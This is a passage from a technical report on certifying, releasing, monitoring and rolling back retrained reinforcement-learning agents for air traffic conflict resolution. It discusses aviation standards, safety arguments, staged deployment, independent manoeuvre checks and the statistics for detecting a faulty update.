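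This is a precedent for neural networks, but a limited one for conflict resolution. A pilot can ignore a poor cruise-altitude suggestion at little risk. Collins could also compare the network's answers with those of an existing algorithm, and a reinforcement-learning agent may have no such reference.

The roadmap also mainly covers aircraft and systems used in flight, so it applies more directly to an agent on board than to one in a control centre. For the wider airspace system, the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* identifies a gap in existing software assurance, which does not consider how models learn from data. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that lawmakers with related concerns about SMART, the FAA's traffic-planning tool, want the Government Accountability Office to review how the agency assessed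 the tool's risks.

### An industry standard that is still a draft

Aviation authorities can avoid duplicating each other's work by accepting the same industry standard, as they already do for conventional software. The standards organisations EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing one for machine learning, known as both ED-324 and ARP6983.

In August 2025, EUROCAE and SAE aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible working group's page, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Agreement has been slow, with about 1,800 comments on the first SAE ballot alone.

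Publishing the standard would not settle how conflict-resolution agents get approved. In a presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the working group limited the first issue to supervised offline learning and excluded functions above design assurance level C, or the equivalent for air traffic systems. An agent that recommends manoeuvres might fall within the level C limit, but one that issues them probably would not, since a wrong instruction could contribute to a collision. The group left reinforcement learning to a second issue, and EUROCAE plans a report by 30 June 2027 on what the standard lacks in that area.

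The two authorities also disagree about what the standard should emphasise. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants the draft to focus less on the development process and more on the finished model. The FAA expects developers to measure, for example, the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how closely its outputs match the correct ones in the data. That match is hard to measure for a conflict-resolution agent, because a conflict may have several good solutions.

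The disagreement affects how much work each update takes. If developers follow the same process for every version, much of their evidence about the process carries over, but they have to measure the finished model again each time. For a retrained agent, the FAA's emphasis on measuring the finished model is safer, because a careful process can still produce a network that fails to resolve conflicts it used to resolve.

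### A safety argument for one update

Developers can organise their evidence as a safety argument, a structured case that connects a claim about safety to the results that support it. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted an existing method for this purpose, called AMLAS, to reinforcement learning. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages:

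1. Define the system, where it operates and what safety requires of the agent.
2. Turn these requirements into a form that developers can train and test for.
3. Write plans for training, internal testing and independent verification.
4. Train the agent and run the internal tests.
5. Have a separate team verify it, using tests that the developers have not seen.
6. Test the agent as part of the whole system and record its errors.

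If the agent fails at one stage, the developers return to an earlier one. Imrie and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated delivery vehicle, which had to reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones:

| Test | Reached destination | Average time in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
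| Internal, 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Verification, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommended revising the plans for training and testing. The example is a good argument for independent tests of difficult cases, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is too close to the minimum to show that the true rate meets it. An average of 15.9 steps also does not show that each mission stayed below 20, because short stays can offset long ones.

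The paper also contains an error that a reviewer of a safety argument should catch. In the formulas for a mathematical check of the vehicle, the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle" are swapped. Taken literally, the first formula requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

Imrie and colleagues designed the cycle for use during development, but developers could also apply it to an update after approval. If the agent in the earlier example fails in 9% of merges and 0.1% of head-on conflicts, its developers might claim that, in the approved sectors, the new version loses separation in no more than 1% of merges and no more than 0.12% of head-on conflicts, and stays within the existing limits for crossing and overtaking.

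The first retrained version in that example failed in only 0.5% of merges but in 2.1% of head-on conflicts. The argument would therefore fail at stage 5, even though the agent's average had improved. The developers would return to stage 3, add old scenarios to the training plan and train another version. For that version, they could reuse part of the earlier work:

| Stage | Reusable from the approved version | New for the update |
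|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | System description and known hazards | Hazards specific to merges |
| 2. Requirements | Limits for the old geometries | Limit for merges |
| 3. Plans | Scenario generator and old scenarios | Merging scenarios and fresh hidden tests |
| 4. Training | Reward function and training program | Weights, training record and internal results |
| 5. Verification | Test programs and regression suite | Results for every geometry |
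| 6. Deployment | Hardware evidence and integration tests | Results with the new weights |

The material that carries over is mostly descriptions, requirements and tools. The old test results serve mainly as a baseline. The verification team also needs new hidden tests if developers have trained the agent on conflicts from the old ones.

Some agent designs let developers reuse more of the evidence. If an agent combines a fixed policy with a limited correction, as described earlier, developers can retrain the correction network without invalidating evidence about the policy's clearest decisions, provided that the policy and the limit stay the same. Developers who expect frequent updates have a good reason to choose this design from the start, even if it performs slightly worse.

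AMLAS-RL is useful for an update mainly because it requires developers to state which old claims the new version must still meet. It does not specify how much evidence is enough for a regulator, and its demonstration used only a simulated vehicle. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the ED-324 working group drew on the original AMLAS, so AMLAS-RL arguments may fit the eventual standard reasonably well.

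### How long the last TCAS revision took

TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on airliners, is a precedent for correcting a safety system already in service. Version 7 could reverse an instruction, such as from climb to descend, if the situation changed, but it could fail to do so when two aircraft climbed or descended together at nearly the same height. Eurocontrol had already proposed a correction when two aircraft descending in this way collided near Überlingen in July 2002.

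Version 7.1 improved the reversal logic, partly by checking whether the crew was following its instruction. It also replaced the message "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old message by climbing or descending faster instead of more slowly. Engineers supported the changes with recorded incidents and with simulations that compared the old and new logic on modelled traffic.

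The US standards organisation RTCA published the revised specification in June 2008. Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011 then required version 7.1 on new airliners from March 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015. The correction therefore became mandatory across the European fleet more than 13 years after the collision and more than seven years after the specification was published.

An agent in a control centre could avoid much of the second delay, because its provider would update a few computers instead of thousands of aircraft. The six years before the specification are a more worrying precedent. TCAS follows written rules, so engineers could identify the faulty logic and show reviewers what they had changed. Reviewers of a retrained network would need tests to find out which decisions had changed.

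### Approving each version or approving the procedure

A regulator could approve each new version separately, or it could approve an update procedure once. The procedure would fix what developers may change and which tests each version must pass. Developers could then release any version that meets those conditions, and the regulator would audit their records.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act is a rule of the second kind. Changes that a provider plans and documents at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, even if the system continues to learn in use. The rule does not apply directly to aviation. The Act affects aviation through Article 108, which requires future aviation rules to take account of Chapter III, Section 2, but Article 43 is in Section 5. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to Section 2, so an equivalent rule for aircraft or air traffic systems would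 have to come from aviation law.

The best reason to approve a procedure is that delay keeps a worse version in use. Suppose a region has 10,000 conflicts a month, 500 of them merges. The old version fails in 45 of those merges, and a new version that keeps all its earlier skills would fail in two or three. If approval takes six months, the old version will fail about 255 more times than the new one would have. The provider could hand merges to controllers instead, but they would then have 3,000 extra conflicts to resolve over the six months. Slow approval also encourages developers to combine many changes in one release, which makes it harder to find the cause of a new failure.

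Approving each version separately gives an independent team a chance to find problems the developers missed. How much this helps depends on whether the team runs its own tests. In the earlier example, there was a 46% chance that at least one of 12 harmful updates would pass the developers' test. If a regulator also ran its own tests and caught four in five of the harmful updates that passed, that chance would fall to 11%. It would probably stay close to 46% if the regulator only reread the developers' results.

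Limits fixed in advance also have an awkward gap. Developers retrain an agent because it has met traffic that they did not expect, and they cannot describe that traffic in a procedure written years earlier. They can, however, define the boundaries of the agent's job:

| Proposed change | Decision under an approved procedure |
|---|---|
| More recordings of merges in the approved sectors | Developers may release after the tests |
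| A new geometry within the approved range of speeds, angles and aircraft numbers | Developers may release after the tests, with notice to the regulator |
| More aircraft than the approved maximum | Regulator decides |
| Use in another control centre | Regulator decides |
| A new kind of manoeuvre, a new reward or looser test limits | Regulator decides |
| Any version that exceeds a failure limit | No release |

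Such a procedure would go further than current European law, under which the authority approves the complete change. It may fit more easily with the FAA's roadmap, which requires safety assurance for each new version but does not specify how much of that work the agency must review itself. Developers in both Europe and the United States would still have to test every version in full.

Regulators might want to approve each version at first and switch to approving the update procedure once it has a good record. Building a convincing record would take a long time. At two updates a year, ten updates would take five years, and even if none of them caused a problem, the true share of harmful updates could still be as high as 26%.

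A regulator could learn more by testing the procedure on agents with known faults. It could prepare 60 of them, such as one that has forgotten how to resolve head-on conflicts and another that turns the wrong way when a slow aircraft is climbing, and submit them without saying what is wrong. If the procedure rejected all 60, the regulator could be 95% confident that its chance of missing such a fault is below 5%. The test would not show how well the procedure finds faults that nobody thought to include, so the regulator should continue to check some real updates independently.

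This kind of procedure would suit offline retraining much better than online learning, because it requires testing each version before release. The 30,000-encounter test described earlier takes about 100 hours on one computer. An agent that changed its weights every hour would have changed them about 100 times before the first test finished.

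## Releasing the new version, watching it and going back

A retrained agent can pass its tests and gain approval but still have a fault. In the earlier example, there was an 11% chance that at least one of 12 harmful updates would get past both the developers and the regulator. Developers can limit the damage by releasing each version in stages and keeping the old one ready to restore.

### Four stages and their conditions

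These stages would suit an agent that will eventually issue manoeuvres itself:

| Stage | What the new version does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Receives live data, but its proposals affect nothing | Its proposals fail an independent check no more often than the old version's |
| Advice | Proposes manoeuvres to a controller | Controllers reject its proposals no more often than the old version's |
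| One sector or fleet | Issues manoeuvres, which a controller can override | Six months without an alarm from live monitoring |
| Wider use | Does the same in more sectors or fleets | The same limits hold in each one |

Developers should set the conditions for expanding a release before the first stage, while nobody has a reason to relax them. The FAA released SMART, its traffic-planning tool, in stages. According to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026), an FAA adviser in June described the coming launch as a "bounded introduction", limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. Ryan reports that lawmakers had asked about the condition for SMART's later expansion from Washington to the whole country, but that condition is unclear.

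Even the advice stage would be new for conflict resolution in Britain. Carvell and colleagues explain in their action-stacking study that the most advanced tools there predict conflicts and let controllers try out an instruction, but never suggest one.

The condition for leaving this stage must allow for differences between controllers. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers. In some of them, controllers mostly changed headings, while in others they preferred to change altitudes. A controller may therefore reject safe advice out of habit. Comparing how often the same controllers reject advice from the old and new versions removes part of this effect. The controllers should also be qualified. In one study in the survey, students with three hours of training chose speed changes 19% of the time, whereas professionals rarely choose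 them.

The European project JARVIS ran a trial of this kind in simulation. Eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, handled traffic with a conflict detector alone, with added advice from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions, and with added advice based on expert judgement. Comparing the other two conditions with the first can show whether advice helps at all. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* gives no results because the organisers considered it too early to share them.

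### What shadow mode cannot show

In shadow mode, developers can see whether the new version can process live data, whether it responds in time, and where it disagrees with the old version, but not what effect its manoeuvres would have had, because no aircraft follows them.

Suppose the new version proposes a 20-degree left turn in the first example of this report, but the controller turns the aircraft 10 degrees right. The live data then shows only the traffic after the right turn. The new version makes its next proposal for a situation it would not have created, and it is never tested on the results of its own turn.

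These differences add up over a flight. If the new version disagrees with the instruction given in 20% of decisions, and a flight involves five decisions, only 0.8⁵ = 33% of flights would have gone the same way under the new version. Controllers may also resolve the hardest conflicts before the agent would have acted, and shadow mode cannot show how pilots would respond to the agent's instructions.

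Developers can fill part of this gap by letting simulated aircraft follow the new version's instructions. Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, planned to do this in 2026. According to Karp and Iannotta in *Aerospace America*, live data would flow one way out of the London Area Control Centre at Swanwick. An agent would then direct simulated aircraft in a digital copy of the airspace, and researchers would compare its performance with the on-duty controllers' performance. A search in late 2026 found no published result.

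The simulated traffic in such a trial responds to the agent, but the response is only as accurate as the simulator's predictions. If the agent turns a simulated aircraft that the controller left alone, there is no live record of how the real aircraft would have flown after that turn.

### The Bluebird trials of 2025

Bluebird has published results from testing AI agents with an exam for trainee controllers. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how instructors from the NATS training college watched each agent handle three simulated half-hour exercises that developers had kept out of its practice material. The instructors graded safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A separate assessor made the final judgement.

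Neither agent in these trials was a trained neural network. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for an efficient set of flight paths. The assessor judged them as follows:

| Agent and round | Good enough in | Not good enough in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling technique and planning |
| Hawk, January | Nothing | All four areas |
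| Hawk, August | Controlling technique, planning and coordination | Safety |

The safety grades are the most useful result for developers of conflict-resolution agents. Falcon had no losses of separation in any exercise and still failed on safety. The assessor noted that Hawk also maintained separation throughout, but recorded one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, whatever the wind or the pilot's reaction time. An agent fails this standard if it puts two aircraft on converging paths and plans to turn one later, but a count of losses of separation would not reveal the failure.

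Hawk's improvement shows that written comments can guide an update. After the first round, its developers changed its rules to detect conflicts earlier and give more priority to reaching the agreed exit levels. However, Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so the second round probably reused them. By then, the developers had read detailed comments on Hawk's mistakes in those exercises, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other exercises.

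The grades are fairly consistent. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and they agreed about as well on agents as on trainees. The grades are therefore reliable enough to find weaknesses, but a release should not depend on one instructor's opinion.

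In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned in the exam so that it could keep up in real time. The agent then sometimes struggled with long-term planning, which caused it to fail. Developers should therefore test each version at live speed on the computer that will run it.

Bluebird also has reinforcement-learning agents, but Pepper and colleagues report only the rule-based and optimisation agents taking part in the two rounds. They consider certified use in live operations a significant long-term challenge.

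### When two aircraft carry different versions

A single agent in a control centre that directs both aircraft can choose compatible turns. If each aircraft has its own agent on board, the agents may be different versions, which can be dangerous together even if each is safe on its own.

Suppose two aircraft are 40 miles apart at the same level and fly straight at each other, both at 480 knots. The old version always turns right in a head-on conflict, and the new one has learned to turn left. Aircraft A flies east and turns right, towards the south. B flies west and turns left, also towards the south:

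| A turns | B turns | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| 10° right | 10° right | 6.9 miles |
| 10° left | 10° left | 6.9 miles |
| 10° right | Not at all | 3.5 miles |
| 20° right | Not at all | 6.9 miles |
| 10° right | 10° left | 0 miles |

Either convention works if both aircraft run the same version, but with different versions they stay on a collision course and meet after about 2.5 minutes. If one agent notices after a minute and acts alone, it has to turn a further 25 degrees to pass 5.2 miles away. If both notice, they may correct in the same direction again and remain in conflict.

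A gradual release makes such encounters common. If a share p of aircraft have the new version and aircraft meet at random, the share of conflicts between aircraft with different versions is 2p(1 − p). That is 18% when a tenth of the fleet has the update and 50% when half of it does. Releasing by sector avoids most of these encounters, but only if every aircraft changes version at the sector boundary.

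If every aircraft switches to the new version at the same moment, aircraft running different versions never meet. But any fault then reaches the whole fleet at once, which a staged release would avoid. A simultaneous switch is also hard to arrange. For TCAS version 7.1, the European deadlines for new and existing airliners were more than three years apart.

With explicit coordination, the aircraft exchange messages. If A announces a right turn, B's agent may choose only manoeuvres compatible with that turn, so B also turns right and they pass 6.9 miles apart. This works for any pair of versions that use the same message format. Coordination depends on a working radio link, and three aircraft can still receive conflicting messages, as in the rare ACAS X failures described earlier.

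A fixed right-of-way rule needs no messages between aircraft. The international rules of the air require pilots who approach each other head-on to turn right. Developers can enforce this outside the neural network by removing left turns from the available actions in head-on conflicts. Retraining then cannot erase the rule. All versions must define "head-on" in the same way. Otherwise, when two paths are 15 degrees from exactly opposite, one agent might classify the conflict as head-on and the other as crossing. The rule can also force an aircraft to turn towards a third one.

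The fixed rule is the best starting point for agents on board, because it still works when a message is lost or an aircraft misses an update. Coordination can then handle the cases where turning right is unsafe. Either way, developers should test every pairing of versions that could meet in service. Retiring old versions promptly limits this testing, because two versions make three pairings, counting each version with itself, but five make 15.

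### A check on every manoeuvre

A separate program can check each manoeuvre before any aircraft flies it. It projects the new path with the closest-approach formula from the first section and compares it with every nearby aircraft. If any pair would lose separation, the program rejects the manoeuvre, looks for a geometric solution and projects that too.

In the first example, the third aircraft flies parallel to own aircraft, 8 miles to the south. The agent proposes a 10-degree right turn, which the check rejects because it would cause a second conflict, with the parallel aircraft. The check then tries other turns in steps of 5 degrees. Every right turn converges with the parallel aircraft, and left turns of 5, 10 and 15 degrees pass less than 5 miles from the intruder, so the smallest turn that clears both is 20 degrees left. If no turn works, the check can try a change of level or alert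 the controller.

The check should assume that no further instruction will follow, a standard both Bluebird agents failed to meet. It should also add a margin for wind and late responses. A larger margin catches more bad manoeuvres but also rejects more good ones.

Developers should write and test the check separately from the agent, and ideally give it another source of position data, because one wrong position could otherwise cause errors in both. They should also leave the check unchanged when they retrain the agent, so that the number of times it steps in can be compared across versions.

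### Counting interventions

Suppose the agent handles 2,000 conflicts a month and, from long experience, the check should step in about twice a month. After an update, it steps in four times. This could be a doubling of the agent's error rate or just chance. If interventions are independent and m are expected, the probability of exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−m) mᵏ / k!

With m = 2, the probability of four or more is 14%, so a single month with four interventions is weak evidence. Waiting longer separates the two explanations:

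| Period | Expected normally | Expected after a doubling | Alarm at | False-alarm rate | Chance of catching the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 3 months | 6 | 12 | 11 | 4% | 65% |
| 6 months | 12 | 24 | 19 | 4% | 87% |
| 12 months | 24 | 48 | 33 | 5% | 99% |

If developers release a new version every month, they will replace most versions that double the error rate before noticing the problem. At this traffic level, two updates a year is about the fastest pace that gives developers enough monitoring data to judge each version before releasing the next.

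The time needed to detect a doubling depends on how quickly conflicts accumulate. At 2,000 conflicts a month, it takes six months to reach 12,000, which a whole region with 10,000 a month would reach in about five weeks. Starting in one small sector therefore spreads the interventions needed to detect a doubling over a longer time without reducing their number.

A small first stage is much better at containing large faults. In the earlier example, retraining raised the head-on failure rate from 0.1% to 2.1%. If 200 of the 2,000 monthly conflicts are head-on and the check catches every failure, head-on interventions rise from 0.2 a month to 4.2. An alarm triggered by three head-on interventions in a month would go off falsely in about 0.1% of months without the fault and catch the fault in 79% of months with it. Developers should therefore count interventions separately for each geometry as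 well as in total.

The counts also need adjusting for traffic. If summer brings 20% more conflicts, the expected number of interventions in six months rises to 14.4, and the false-alarm rate for a threshold of 19 rises from 4% to about 14%. Interventions can also cluster, for example on a day of strong wind, which causes more false alarms than the formula predicts.

### Going back to the old version

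Some events, such as an unexplained loss of separation, should trigger a rollback immediately because they mean that both the agent and the check failed. For slower signs of trouble, the right alarm level depends on how disruptive a rollback is. Lowering the six-month alarm from 19 interventions to 16 raises the chance of detecting a doubled intervention rate from 87% to 97%, but also raises the false-alarm rate from 4% to 16%.

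A rollback restores the old version's weaknesses. If developers retrained the agent because it failed in 9% of merges, they must also bring back the restriction that sent merges to controllers. With merges at 5% of traffic, controllers would get 100 extra conflicts a month, which they may have stopped expecting. A lower alarm level is sensible if they can handle this work.

Switching back to the old version also needs planning. Suppose the new version has turned an aircraft off its route and is due to turn it back in three minutes. The old version didn't make that plan and may do something else. It is safer to let the new version finish resolving conflicts already in progress, with the check active, or to hand them to a controller. Developers should rehearse the switch and keep the old version's software, settings and input format working until the new version has proved reliable. When they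 apply for approval of the update, they should also ask the regulator to approve a possible return to the old version.

### What controllers have to relearn

Controllers who work with an agent learn its habits, such as how early it acts and which way it usually turns. After an update, some of those expectations are wrong. If the new version turns an aircraft left where the old one turned it right, a controller who expects a right turn may clear another aircraft into the space on the left.

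Controllers would learn slowly, from experience, how the new version behaves. Suppose 40 controllers share the 2,000 monthly conflicts and the update changes 5% of manoeuvres. Each controller would see 50 conflicts a month, two or three of them with a different manoeuvre. A change that affects one conflict in 1,000 would come up for each controller about once in 20 months, probably after the next update.

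Developers can shorten this by running both versions on the same simulated conflicts and selecting those where the two versions' manoeuvres differ most. Controllers can then practise on these cases before the release. Bluebird's simulator already has suitable tools. According to Pepper and colleagues, controllers can see an agent's planned manoeuvres if the agent supplies them, take over individual aircraft, and replay a run.

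Developers should also consider how understandable an update is when choosing between candidates. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes assessing an agent's interpretability, including whether its reasoning is coherent and it uses standard wording, alongside safety, planning and coordination. If two versions are equally safe, the one that changes fewer familiar manoeuvres is easier to work with.

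Overrides will probably rise for a few weeks after a release, even if the new version is better, because controllers do not yet know what to expect. Developers should therefore not treat every early override as a fault. Controllers can also help design the stages, since they know which sectors have enough spare capacity for a trial. The FAA seems to have missed this opportunity with SMART. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that, according to the controllers' union, the agency did not consult it on design, testing or implementation.

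### Whether an agent should learn in service

With online learning, an agent could start improving after its first unfamiliar conflict in service, whereas a frozen agent keeps its old weakness until the next release.

Online learning mostly loses this advantage when the geometry is rare. In the earlier example, a region had 20 conflicts a month with a geometry new to the agent. An online learner would need about 42 years to encounter 10,000 such conflicts, whereas a simulator can generate and run 10,000 variants in 33 hours. Online learning is faster only when a change affects much of the traffic at once, such as a new route structure or speed procedure. Developers often know about these changes in advance and can train for them. Other changes, such as a shift in the wind, can be included in a frozen model's inputs.

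Exploration is another problem, because a reinforcement-learning agent usually has to try manoeuvres it does not currently prefer to learn which work best. If it makes five decisions in each of 2,000 monthly conflicts and picks a random action 1% of the time, it runs 100 experiments a month. If one in 20 of these is unsafe, the check has to intervene five extra times a month, on top of the two in normal operation. Without exploration, the agent would be safer but could go on using a poor manoeuvre because it never tries a better one.

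The check can also corrupt what the agent learns. When the check replaces a dangerous turn proposed by the agent with a safe one, the learning algorithm may credit the dangerous turn for the aircraft passing safely. Developers can prevent this by recording the manoeuvre actually flown and penalising the rejected proposal.

Constant learning also undermines the other safeguards in this section. At this traffic level, an agent that updates every hour handles fewer than three conflicts per version, far short of the 12,000 needed to detect a doubled error rate. If each aircraft learns from its own flights, nearly every conflict involves two different versions. A rollback could return the agent only to its last tested version, which would discard everything it has learned since.

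After an accident, investigators need to know which weights produced the decision. With a frozen model, they can load the version in service, feed it the recorded inputs and test what would have changed its decision. Keeping every version of a model that keeps learning in service is feasible. A network with a million weights takes about 4 megabytes, so hourly copies for a year would take about 35 gigabytes. Investigators could then reproduce the decision, but they would find it much harder to establish which of thousands of earlier experiences had led to it, or how many other aircraft had learned the same mistake.

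Developers can get some of the speed without most of these risks by training a copy of the agent continuously on incoming data while the frozen version handles the traffic. The copy can enter testing as soon as it does better on the new cases, without waiting for the next scheduled training run. Developers could also let the agent adjust a few quantities in service, such as its estimate of how quickly an aircraft type descends, within a fully tested range. Learning the whole policy in service would be much harder to justify, even if regulators had a process for approving it.
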